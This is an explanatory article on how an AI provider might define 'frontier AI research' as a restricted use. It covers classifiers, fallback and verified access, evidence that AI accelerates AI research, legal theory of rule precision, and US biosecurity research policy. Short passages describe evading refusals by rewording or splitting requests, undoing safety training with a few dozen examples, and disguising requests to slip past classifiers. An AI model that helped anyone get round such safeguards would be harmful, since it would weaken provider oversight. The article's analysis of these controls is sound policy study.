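# Defining restricted uses of AI models: can "frontier AI research" be a category for access control?

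## What a use restriction is and why AI research became one

A use restriction is a rule that forbids or limits one kind of activity with an artificial intelligence (AI) model and leaves the rest open. The provider, the company that runs the model and decides who may use it and for what, sets the rule. The restricted kind of activity is called a use category, and familiar examples are offensive hacking and making biological weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, added a less familiar category, frontier AI research, meaning research and development that advances the most capable general AI models. It began limiting help with this research when it released Claude Fable 5, and the limit applied to that model.

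Most people would recognise the older categories of restricted use as dangerous by name. AI research, by contrast, is a large and mostly open field, and much of it has little to do with the most capable models. A provider that wants to restrict the worrying part has to define that part and then sort its customers' requests by that definition.

### How a provider controls a hosted model

Anthropic hosts its models, which means that it keeps the weights (the numbers produced by training that make a model work) on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. Every request and answer therefore passes through Anthropic's systems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) surveys the mitigations that members of this industry association, who are leading AI developers, use when they host models this way. If a company publishes its weights instead, anyone can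 run the model privately and retrain it, and a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough to undo a model's safety training.

The simplest control is a contract. The blogger mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that Anthropic's consumer terms forbid customers to build competing products with Claude. Anthropic's usage policy also bans distillation, the training of a new model on another model's answers. Terms of service don't block a request when it is made, but they give the provider grounds to close an account once it learns of a breach. Their usefulness therefore depends on how well the provider can detect breaches. Account checks help by verifying customers' identities, excluding certain countries, and making it hard for one person to open many accounts.

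Developers also build some control into the model itself. They train it on examples of requests it should decline, then reward it for answers that human or AI raters prefer. Users can get around the resulting refusals by rewording a request or splitting it into steps, and a model with too much of this training refuses ordinary medical questions.

Classifiers, which are automated checks that divide requests into allowed and restricted ones, do most of the sorting. A provider can instruct a general language model to classify requests, which is quick to set up but expensive to run on every request. It can also train a smaller model, or use a probe, a very simple classifier that works on the main model's internal calculations and adds almost no delay. For one well-known trained classifier, Anthropic's staff wrote rules describing permitted and restricted content, used a language model to generate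 examples from the rules, and trained the classifier on those examples. The wording of the category therefore directly affects what the classifier learns, and generating examples does not resolve cases that the people writing the rules could not decide.

When a classifier flags a request, the provider can block the answer, end the session, pass the exchange to a human reviewer, or use fallback, which sends the request to a less capable model. Anthropic used fallback in Fable 5 for flagged requests about biology and cybersecurity, sending them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifying the user. More than 95 percent of early sessions involved no fallback, according to Anthropic's launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That figure doesn't measure how many of the remaining sessions contained false positives, which are requests the classifier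 flagged even though they fell outside the written category.

The last instrument is verified access, a programme that lifts a restriction for users whose identity and purpose the provider has checked. It exists because much knowledge is dual use, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of medical researchers who need to discuss a pathogen's characteristics to develop a vaccine. Their questions may match a weapon-maker's word for word, in which case a classifier that sees only the text cannot separate the two, but a check on the person can. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes such exemptions for trusted users among its protections against chemical and biological weapons.

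### Restrictions on a model, a user and a use

A restriction can apply to a model, its users or its uses, and the events of June 2026 include all three. Anthropic released one underlying model in two configurations. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to approved partners, as AI News' *anthropic launches claude fable 5 with trust based ai access* describes. This was a restriction on users. Claude Fable 5 was open to the general public, but its safeguards against certain tasks were restrictions on use. On June 12, Anthropic suspended access to both after a US government export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. The suspension was a restriction on the model while it lasted. By September, Anthropic was again offering a model in two forms, one of them for general use with extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, according to its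 *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

These limits require very different amounts of knowledge to enforce. A provider can withhold a model knowing only its name, but this stops all the harmless work along with the rest. Excluding a user requires facts about a person or an organisation, which the provider can check once and review occasionally. Restricting a use requires a judgement about every request, and often about a larger project that the request is a small part of. Only a use restriction leaves most people's access intact, and it is also the only one of these limits that requires a definition of the activity. Providers can combine limits, as with verified access, which exempts certain users from a use restriction.

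### The safety reason and the commercial reason

Anthropic gave two reasons for the new category in the original wording of the system card for Fable 5, the document describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards. It introduced the limits "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". It also said that its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and that enforcing this through safeguards would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". The software developer Willison (2026) copied the passage on his blog the day after the release.

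The safety reason for restricting AI research is that a capable model can help a customer build another capable model that lacks its safeguards. The provider's classifiers, refusals and account checks apply to the model it hosts, but they don't carry over to the new one. The customer holds the new weights and may leave the safeguards out, or publish the weights for anyone to use. A hosted model that refuses every direct question about weapons could therefore still contribute to a weapon, by helping to build a second model that answers them. Anthropic makes a broader version of this point in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which names AI itself as a field in which very fast progress could threaten international security. Faster AI research could bring on all the other dangers in the policy, including biological weapons, before anyone has prepared for them.

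This harm is much less direct than the harm in biology. It requires a second model that is at least about as capable as the first and has weaker safeguards, and most AI research doesn't lead to such a model. The idea that a customer's request is the hazard is also fairly recent. In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum already counted AI research among its members' main areas of concern, alongside weapons and cyberattacks, but the concern was AI systems that improve themselves or do research autonomously.

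The commercial reason is simpler. A company that spends heavily on a model does not want rivals to use it to catch up. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* interpreted this as the unstated motive behind the announcement, with Chinese rivals as the main concern.

The commercial and safety reasons both apply to a reckless competitor with large resources, but they lead to different conclusions in almost every other case. A small firm that trains a modest customer-service model to sell against Claude breaks the commercial rule but poses little danger. A government laboratory that builds a very powerful model and never sells it is hardly a competitor, but it is exactly the kind of developer the safety reason concerns. Anthropic's own research is even harder to place, because the commercial reason plainly exempts it, while the safety reason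 does so only if one accepts that Anthropic will guard its next model better than others would guard theirs. Someone drafting the category therefore has to decide which reason it serves, because wording that fits one will be too wide or too narrow for the other.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The factual premise behind the safety reason received its best support so far in November 2026, from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where it interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic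 Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that growth since October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

The estimate calls for caution because it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so it is unclear how far the result extends to messier work. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers", which could be either a safety reason or a commercial one. Readers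 can therefore examine part of the case for a speed-up, but they largely have to take METR's word for how much of it is due to AI.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much researchers' labour would have to increase for the pace of AI progress to double. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. A model's capability depends on training compute and the quality of the methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Better methods come from researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power for experiments stays fixed, progress in methods grows with the square root of labour, so labour must increase about four to nine times. Cotra then adjusts for easy ideas running out sooner at a faster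 pace, and arrives at roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve times.

METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, raised an objection about the compute used to run experiments. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more compute to test them, and that counting this purchase brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. In Tadepalli's formula, progress in methods is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental compute to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone therefore multiplies progress by about 1.5, while doubling both multiplies it by 2.

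Even on this lower estimate, AI is making a large contribution, so the premise seems sound for Anthropic. Its implications for the customers a use restriction would affect are less clear. METR studied a company with enormous computing resources and models it had not yet released. By the same formula, an outside group that got ten times the labour from a hosted model but had no additional computers would speed up its methods by about 3.5 times, from a much lower starting point. No comparable measurement exists for outsiders, and the danger presumably lies with the few who have the hardware to use the help.

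Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced that it had crossed its own threshold for AI research. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in progress. The second condition applies when the company observes or expects progress at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, counting both computing power and efficiency, they would have to improve 81-fold.

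Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 10 for its planned sale of shares. In it, the company said it based its determination about the threshold "on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on observations of current models. Eight days earlier, it had written only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filings and notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them. Anthropic assessed that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but said it was uncertain about this.

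METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the line, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low. METR calculated that figures in the unredacted Risk Report implied an acceleration of 1.97 times, just under two. Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not yet".

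So specialists with inside access, looking at a whole company's output over a year, could not quite agree whether AI research had sped up enough to count. A provider that restricts a use has much less to go on, only a customer's request and perhaps the ones before it. In biology, the subject of a request is often a warning sign, since few people ask about enhancing a pathogen for unrelated work. The work that goes into a frontier model looks like other computing work. Engineers collect text and remove the duplicates, as they would for a search engine. They spread a long calculation over thousands of processors and restart it when one fails, as weather forecasters do. The mathematics is mostly linear algebra, calculus and statistics, and on an ordinary day the task is to find out why a program runs slowly or crashes. When the same code, tools and mathematics serve both frontier AI research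 and ordinary software work, it is unclear where to draw a line between them.

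## How to tell whether a category is too broad or too narrow

Legal theorists call a rule over-inclusive if it covers activity that does not cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent, and under-inclusive if it leaves out activity that does. *Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) illustrates both with a minimum driving age of sixteen. The rule is meant to limit driving to responsible people, and it uses age as a rough sign of responsibility. It therefore keeps some careful fifteen-year-olds from driving and lets some reckless adults drive, which legislators know when they pass it.

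Whether a category is too broad depends on what it is for. Blocking the small firm with the customer-service model is over-inclusion under the safety reason, but a success under the commercial one. Below, "harm" means only the harm in the safety reason.

An official could avoid both faults by setting the rule aside whenever it gives a bad result. In Schauer's view, such an official is using a rule of thumb and deciding each case on its merits, since a true rule counts as a reason even where it fits badly. Most real decisions lie between these extremes. A rule that is too broad also seems easier to correct than one that is too narrow. If a restaurant has a "No dogs allowed" sign, a waiter who admits a well-behaved guide dog narrows the rule, which seems a modest use of discretion. A waiter who turns away a pig widens the rule, which looks like a larger claim of authority, although Schauer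 adds that the comparison depends on which official mistakes one considers worse. A provider will annoy few customers by waiving a flag on a harmless request, but many more by blocking work that its published category never mentioned.

Even a rule that suits its purpose is written in words whose meaning is unclear at the edges. In 1958 the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule against taking vehicles into a public park. It plainly covers a car, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are doubtful. Hart concluded that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and "a penumbra of debatable cases", in a passage reproduced on Harvard's *legal theory* page. Some doubts arise only when something turns up that the drafters never considered. Philosophers call this possibility open texture, and Schauer points out that it can spoil even a rule that seemed to fit perfectly. A category about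 the frontier of AI research is unusually exposed to this problem because nobody has yet done much of the work it should cover.

Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, doubted that even the core cases were clear. He imagined patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller argued that one can't tell whether the rule applies to it without asking what the rule is for. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Hart was arguing against the legal realists, who considered legal rules largely indeterminate. Hart thought they had studied too many appeal cases, which reach the courts because they are hard. Arguments about AI restrictions can go wrong in the same way. The requests that customers complain about probably come mostly from the penumbra, so they don't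 show how well the category sorts the millions of others.

### Precise rules and flexible standards

A drafter can choose a precise rule, which settles the answer in advance, or a flexible standard, which states the goal and leaves the answer to whoever applies it. Diver (1983), in *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules*, compares them using the retirement of airline pilots. Suppose a regulator wants pilots to stop flying when the expected cost of accidents exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. It could forbid anyone to fly a commercial aircraft after their sixtieth birthday, as the US did at the time. It could forbid anyone to fly who poses "an unreasonable risk of an accident". Or it could publish tables of age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other measurements, and disqualify pilots with certain combinations.

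Diver judges such wordings by their transparency (whether people agree on what the words mean), accessibility (how easily people can apply them to a case) and congruence (how well the results match the goal). The birthday rule is the most transparent, but it grounds many pilots who should keep flying. The risk standard seems to match the goal, but two examiners may understand "unreasonable" differently. The tables may sort pilots accurately but are hard to use. Adding exceptions doesn't help much, because a regulator that lets especially fit sixty-year-olds fly must then choose how to define "especially fit", with the same trade-offs.

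Diver also suggests measuring these qualities by giving hypothetical cases to a sample of the people who would have to follow the rule. The share of answers that match the rulemaker's intention measures congruence, the agreement among respondents measures transparency, and the time they need measures accessibility. Diver considered these expensive and imperfect proxies, but an AI provider could run the test quite easily. It could write a few hundred borderline requests and have its policy staff, some outside researchers and the classifier sort them.

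The best wording depends on the costs of mistakes and disputes. Diver's classification of these costs, which builds on *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974), covers the rate of compliance, the losses from over- and under-inclusion, and the costs of writing and applying the rule. Precise rules usually cost more to write, because the drafters have to gather information and settle their disagreements at the start, but they cost less to apply. A precise rule is therefore better suited to a large volume of cases, and a more flexible or intricate one to cases where errors are very costly. A provider handles a very large volume of requests and its errors could be very costly, so the theory gives it reasons to choose either kind of rule. Using a language model as the classifier eases this conflict a little, because it can apply a vague standard to each request far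 more cheaply than a tribunal could, though customers will find the results no easier to predict.

People also adapt to a rule once they know it. Louis Kaplow's entry on the precision of legal rules at FindLaw gives the example of taxpayers who devise complicated schemes to get around simple rules. More complex rules may then be unavoidable, and may even save money if they discourage the schemes. It is therefore risky to judge a category only on the requests customers send today, since those who most want to evade it will change their wording.

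### Schuett's six requirements

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists the requirements a legal definition should meet and traces each to EU or US law or to good legislative practice.

| Requirement | What the definition should do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| No over-inclusion | Leave out cases that need no regulation | Proportionality |
| No under-inclusion | Take in the cases that do need it | Effectiveness |
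| Precision | Make clear whether a given case falls under it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandability | Follow ordinary language, so that non-experts can in principle apply it | Legal certainty, US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicability | Work with little effort and with the information people usually have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexibility | Remain usable as technology changes | Good legislative practice |

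Schuett wrote for governments, and warns that the list of requirements is probably incomplete and that scoring a definition against it is subjective. The requirements still apply well to a provider's use category. Practicability may be the hardest to meet, because a provider usually has only the text of a request.

According to Schuett, existing definitions of "artificial intelligence" fail the first three requirements. A definition that covers any system able to achieve goals in the world includes harmless game-playing programs. It may also exclude a self-driving car that fails to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. Schuett argues that vagueness is a matter of degree and that, although courts regularly interpret vague words, leaving a term vague passes the drafting problem to judges, who have to meet the same requirements. If a provider trains a classifier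 on a vague category, the classifier's outputs determine what the category covers, without the published reasons a court would give.

Schuett instead proposes starting from the risk and defining its main causes, which may be a technical method, an application or a capability. None of these is sufficient alone, so Schuett recommends combining them, as in "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". (Supervised learning trains a system on examples labelled with the right answers.) Each added condition excludes some harmless systems, but may also exclude some harmful ones.

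Whether a drafter joins conditions with "or" or "and" matters as much as the conditions themselves. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares two versions of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, or models that could be expected to perform as well as those. The "or" guarded against the category becoming too narrow, since better methods would let developers reach the same performance with less computing. The final version dropped the performance test and covered only models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations and cost more than $100 million. Falling prices would bring ordinary developers above the computing threshold, so adding the cost condition kept the category from becoming too broad.

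Such a number is precise, but it measures computing power, which is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. It can also become outdated quickly. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, and the government had to revise it repeatedly. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls "ineffective at best" for several years.

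### Why precise wording matters

People need to know in advance what a rule forbids. Schuett quotes a 1926 decision in which the US Supreme Court held that a law violates due process if people of common intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that when a law's scope is unclear, some companies will do more than it requires out of caution, while others will break it by accident. A researcher who cannot tell whether a project counts as frontier AI research may avoid a restricted model altogether, and the provider's record of flagged requests will not show that lost use.

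Precise wording also makes enforcement more consistent. Diver observes that transparent rules promote equality, because they fix in advance which cases count as alike and make the outcome depend less on who decides. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has generally favoured precise agency rules and has urged the securities, immigration and parole authorities, among others, to write down their policies.

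The wording also affects whether people can appeal, because a person can only contest a decision by arguing that the rule doesn't cover the case. In US law, due process generally requires notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker when the government takes away something a person is entitled to. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) discusses a Georgia law that suspended the licences of uninsured drivers after an accident unless they posted security for the possible damages. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that the state first had to hold a hearing on whether the driver might be liable. Courts allow the government to act before a hearing in an emergency, for instance to seize diseased food.

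These constitutional duties bind governments, and a private provider can refuse a request without a hearing. But if a US legislature made the provider's category law, the standard would be much stricter. Mark and Scher, who support restrictions on dangerous AI, concluded in September 2025 that if the government classified AI research as secret, enforcing this would be a "classic prior restraint", a government ban imposed before publication. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. To justify one, the government has to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

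That test comes from the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop the *New York Times* from publishing classified defence research. In 1979, a lower court did stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case after a newspaper published related material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher stress that the government had direct evidence of what nuclear weapons could do, and they doubt that a speculative danger from AI research would be enough to block publication.

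A licensing scheme has better prospects, according to Mark and Scher. Courts accept licensing schemes that restrict speech if they have clear standards, prompt decisions and judicial review, and if the government bears the burden of justifying a refusal. A law that restricts speech because of its topic must also be "narrowly tailored" to a compelling interest, meaning neither too broad ("over-inclusive") nor too narrow ("under-inclusive"), though the Supreme Court does not demand a perfect fit. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with a language model as their own speech, so a law ordering providers to refuse help with AI research could well face this test.

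A government definition would also be slow to change. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a significant rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60 days or more, and the final review up to 90 days again. Together, these steps could take eight months, not counting drafting. They want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure. A provider can revise its category overnight, but customers may get little notice.

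### Definition error and classification error

Definition error is a mismatch between what the written category covers and what is harmful, and it remains even if the provider applies the category perfectly. Classification error is a mistake in deciding whether a particular request or project falls in the category. Under the pilot rule, grounding a healthy and careful sixty-one-year-old is a definition error, while grounding a fifty-nine-year-old because a clerk misread the birth date is a classification error. Diver makes nearly the same distinction between "misspecification" and "misapplication", and warns that making a rule more transparent may replace misapplication with misspecification.

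Engineers usually measure classification error with two ratios. One is also called precision, but it describes a classifier's flags, not how precise the wording is.

Precision = requests correctly flagged ÷ all requests flagged

Recall = requests correctly flagged ÷ all requests in the category

In an invented example, a provider receives 10 million requests, of which 3,000, or 0.03 percent, fall in the restricted category. (The percentage matches a figure Anthropic gave for its restriction in Claude Fable 5.) The classifier correctly flags 2,700 of the 3,000, so its recall is 90 percent. It also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 9,997,000 requests, or about 10,000. This means 2,700 of its roughly 12,700 flags are correct, a precision of about 21 percent.

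Precision is this low even though the classifier is right about 999 of every 1,000 ordinary requests, because ordinary requests outnumber restricted ones by more than 3,000 to one. At that ratio, an error rate of 0.1 percent on ordinary requests produces more false positives than correct flags. If the provider reduces the error rate to 0.01 percent, false positives fall to about 1,000 and precision rises to 73 percent.

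These figures treat the written category as the target. Now suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million requests are actually harmful, and that the definition covers only 600 of them. The other 2,400 requests in the category are harmless. If the classifier catches harmful and harmless requests in the category equally often, it catches 540 harmful ones. That is 54 percent of the harm and about 4 percent of all flags, or 15 percent at the lower error rate. The two errors multiply:

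Share of harm caught = share of harm covered by the definition × recall = 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54

Harmful share of flags = harmful share of the category × precision = 0.20 × 0.21 = 0.04

A classifier that applied the definition perfectly would eliminate the 10,000 false positives and catch the 300 requests in the category that the weaker classifier missed. It would still catch only 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests, because the definition leaves out the other 400. It would also flag all 2,400 harmless requests in the category, including the 240 that the weaker classifier let through. Four out of five of its flags would be on harmless requests, even though every flag would be correct under the definition.

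Only redrafting the category can fix these faults, but how much this helps depends on the classifier. The table adds a narrower and a broader definition to the example, again with invented numbers. Recall stays at 90 percent except in the last column, where the classifier makes no mistakes.

| Definition | Requests in category | Harmful requests covered | Harm caught | Harmful share of flags, 0.1% wrongly flagged | Harmful share of flags, 0.01% wrongly flagged | Harmful share of flags, perfect classifier |
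|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 1,000 | 500 | 45% | 4% | 24% | 50% |
| Original | 3,000 | 600 | 54% | 4% | 15% | 20% |
| Broad | 10,000 | 900 | 81% | 4% | 8% | 9% |

With the weaker classifier, about 4 percent of what it flags is harmful under every definition, because the many false positives hide the differences among the definitions. A provider in this position could spend months improving the wording and hardly change that share. With a better classifier, the choice of definition matters much more. The narrow definition then disrupts far less of the harmless work, but it misses more than half of the harm.

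The assumption that the classifier catches harmful and harmless requests equally often is probably too optimistic, because customers with harmful aims will disguise their requests, while ordinary researchers will describe their work openly. In the original example, a classifier could catch all 2,400 harmless requests in the category but only 300 of the 600 harmful ones. The provider could then truthfully report a recall of 90 percent (2,700 of 3,000 requests) while catching 30 percent of the harm.

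Some of these quantities are also hard to measure. Precision is the easiest, because reviewers can check a sample of the flagged requests against the written category. To measure recall, they have to find missed requests among the unflagged ones. Here there are 300 in nearly 10 million, or about one in 33,000, so a random sample of 10,000 would most likely contain none. Neither check measures definition error, because both test only whether a request fits the category. Reviewers would have to judge separately whether the request was harmful, which for AI research may depend on what the customer builds months later.

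A provider could try to avoid the problem by training its classifier on such judgements of harm instead of the written category. The classifier might then catch some of the 400 harmful requests that the definition leaves out, and allow some of the 2,400 harmless ones that it covers. But the provider would in effect have adopted a new, unwritten category. Customers would not know what it forbids, and anyone whose request was blocked would have no rule to cite in an appeal.

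## Defining by list and foreseeable result: dual use research of concern

Biologists have faced a similar drafting problem for more than twenty years. Experiments that help doctors prevent or treat a disease sometimes also show how to make it worse. The US government calls the most worrying of these dual use research of concern (DURC), meaning life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. It has tried to define the category by listing dangerous microbes, by listing dangerous results, and by asking experts what an experiment will probably produce. It has changed how it combines these methods several times, so we can compare which definitions cover a given experiment.

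### From seven experiments to fifteen agents

In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made a far deadlier mousepox virus while trying to produce a vaccine that sterilises mice. They had added a gene for an immune-system protein, and the altered virus killed even some vaccinated animals. The case featured in a 2004 report from the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science. Its committee, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, named seven types of experiment that deserved review before they began: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, create resistance to useful drugs, make a microbe more virulent, make it more transmissible, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon.

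The Fink report's seven types of experiment cover any microbe and are defined by their results. A researcher therefore has to predict an experiment's outcome to know whether it needs review, and the mousepox team would probably have predicted wrongly.

On the committee's advice, the government set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which in 2007 proposed the definition that later policies built on. Research is of concern if, on current understanding, it can be reasonably anticipated to yield knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to threaten public health, farming or the environment. "Reasonably anticipated" excludes results that are merely conceivable, and "directly" excludes findings that would need much further work before a weapon-maker could use them. Most of what biologists learn about pathogens would need such work. The board did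 not quantify how probable a result must be or how much further work would exclude it.

The definition bound nobody until the bird flu controversy. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the H5N1 influenza virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The advisory board first asked the journals to leave out details. In March 2012, after reading revised manuscripts, it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Flu researchers halted such work for about a year, according to The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. They resumed in January 2013, a month before the government released two further documents on research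 with H5N1 and other dangerous agents, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The first DURC policy, of March 2012, told federal agencies to examine the research they funded. Another policy, of September 2014, gave universities and other institutions a similar duty for the work in their own laboratories. Both applied only to fifteen agents, among them the Ebola and smallpox viruses, the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, botulinum toxin, and highly pathogenic bird flu. Both also required that the research have at least one of seven effects:

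- making the agent more harmful
- disrupting immunity to it or the effectiveness of a vaccine
- making it resist drugs and other countermeasures, or escape detection
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making a population more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

Suppose a laboratory wants to know which mutations let the plague bacterium survive an antibiotic. The bacterium is on the list, and drug resistance is one of the seven effects, so the researcher refers the project to a review committee at the university. The committee applies a slightly stricter version of the 2007 definition, one that requires a significant threat with broad consequences. It may decide that nobody could directly misapply the result if doctors no longer use the antibiotic, but if the antibiotic is a main treatment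 for plague, the project is probably DURC. A DURC project can still go ahead under a plan agreed with the funder, which might change the experiment, tighten security or limit what the researchers publish.

The list made this test quick to apply, because a biologist who worked with none of the fifteen agents could stop at the first question. The final judgement also excluded many projects. When the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, first reviewed its grants in 2012, it found about ten DURC projects among the several hundred it examined. The policy was written with the ferret experiments in mind, and they would meet every condition.

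### Judging viruses that do not exist yet

A list of known agents is a poor guide to what a laboratory might create, and this one also left out the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for "gain-of-function" studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. The term covered research that makes one of these viruses better at causing disease or at spreading among mammals through respiratory droplets, according to the NIH statement in CenterWatch's *U.S. government institutes funding pause on gain-of-function research*. Newsday reported that studies of naturally occurring strains could continue unless they were reasonably expected to produce such a result. NIH halted 21 projects and later allowed 10 of them to resume.

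One grant shows how hard it was to apply the phrase "reasonable expectation". EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit, used NIH money to study bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In May 2016 it told NIH that its Chinese partners had already built chimeras, viruses assembled from parts of different ones, and it proposed to test how well they infected cells and animals. NIH managers sent the proposal to an internal committee that decided what counted as gain-of-function research, according to emails described in U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. U.S. Right to Know is an advocacy group that campaigns against such research, but nobody disputes the outcome. NIH concluded that there was no reasonable expectation that the chimeras would be more dangerous to people. It let the work proceed on condition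 that the researchers stop and report if a chimera grew more than ten times as well as the original virus.

The condition replaced a prediction with a measurement, which seems sensible when experts can't predict the result. It also depended entirely on the researchers to report what they measured. In 2021 NIH said that mice infected with one chimera became sicker than those infected with the original virus, and that EcoHealth had not reported this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the data in 2018.

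In 2017 the health department ended the pause and adopted a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens", which had no list of agents. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or death. It counted as enhanced if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence. When NIH could reasonably anticipate that a project would create, transfer or use such a pathogen, it had to refer the project to a panel in the department before funding it. Vaccine production and surveillance of natural viruses were exempt.

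By 2021 the panel had received three projects. There may have been very little research of this kind, or the people referring projects may have read the definition narrowly, and outsiders could not tell which from the public record. The phrase "reasonably anticipated" had been central to US policy for over a decade when the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the framework in January 2023. The office found that the health department had set no standard for what the phrase meant, so funding agencies could interpret it subjectively and inconsistently. It recommended that the department write a standard.

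An experiment at Boston University had just raised a different difficulty, which is that whether scientists have enhanced a virus can depend on which parent virus it is compared with. In October 2022, scientists there reported that they had given the original strain of the Covid virus the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The chimera killed 80 percent of the mice they infected, which were a highly susceptible type. Headlines described a deadly new strain, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission, though the university said it had paid for the experiment itself. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the chimera was less lethal than the original virus, which killed all the mice. But Omicron itself killed none of them, and the framework did not settle which parent to use for the comparison.

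Covid did not fit the framework's definition well, because it spreads very easily but kills a small share of those infected. The drafters in 2017 had required both spread and severity, presumably to keep out ordinary colds and flu, but this excluded the kind of virus that later caused the worst pandemic in a century. By 2022 the advisory board was drafting an extension of the rules beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the *New York Times*.

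### The two categories of May 2024

The White House's May 2024 policy combined the two approaches. For DURC, it kept a list of agents but expanded it from fifteen to the much longer federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, plus other high-risk microbes. It also raised the number of effects to nine. For pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, it relied on a description. The policy dropped "gain of function" as the name of the category because the term was somewhat vague, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Recreating an extinct pathogen would draw the strictest scrutiny, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported.

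The policy also answered the auditors by defining "reasonably anticipated". A result qualified if people with relevant expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They did not need to be confident it would happen, but a highly unlikely result did not count, even if it was technically possible. This gives experts a shared standard but no numerical threshold, so they could still disagree about whether a 2 percent chance is trivial.

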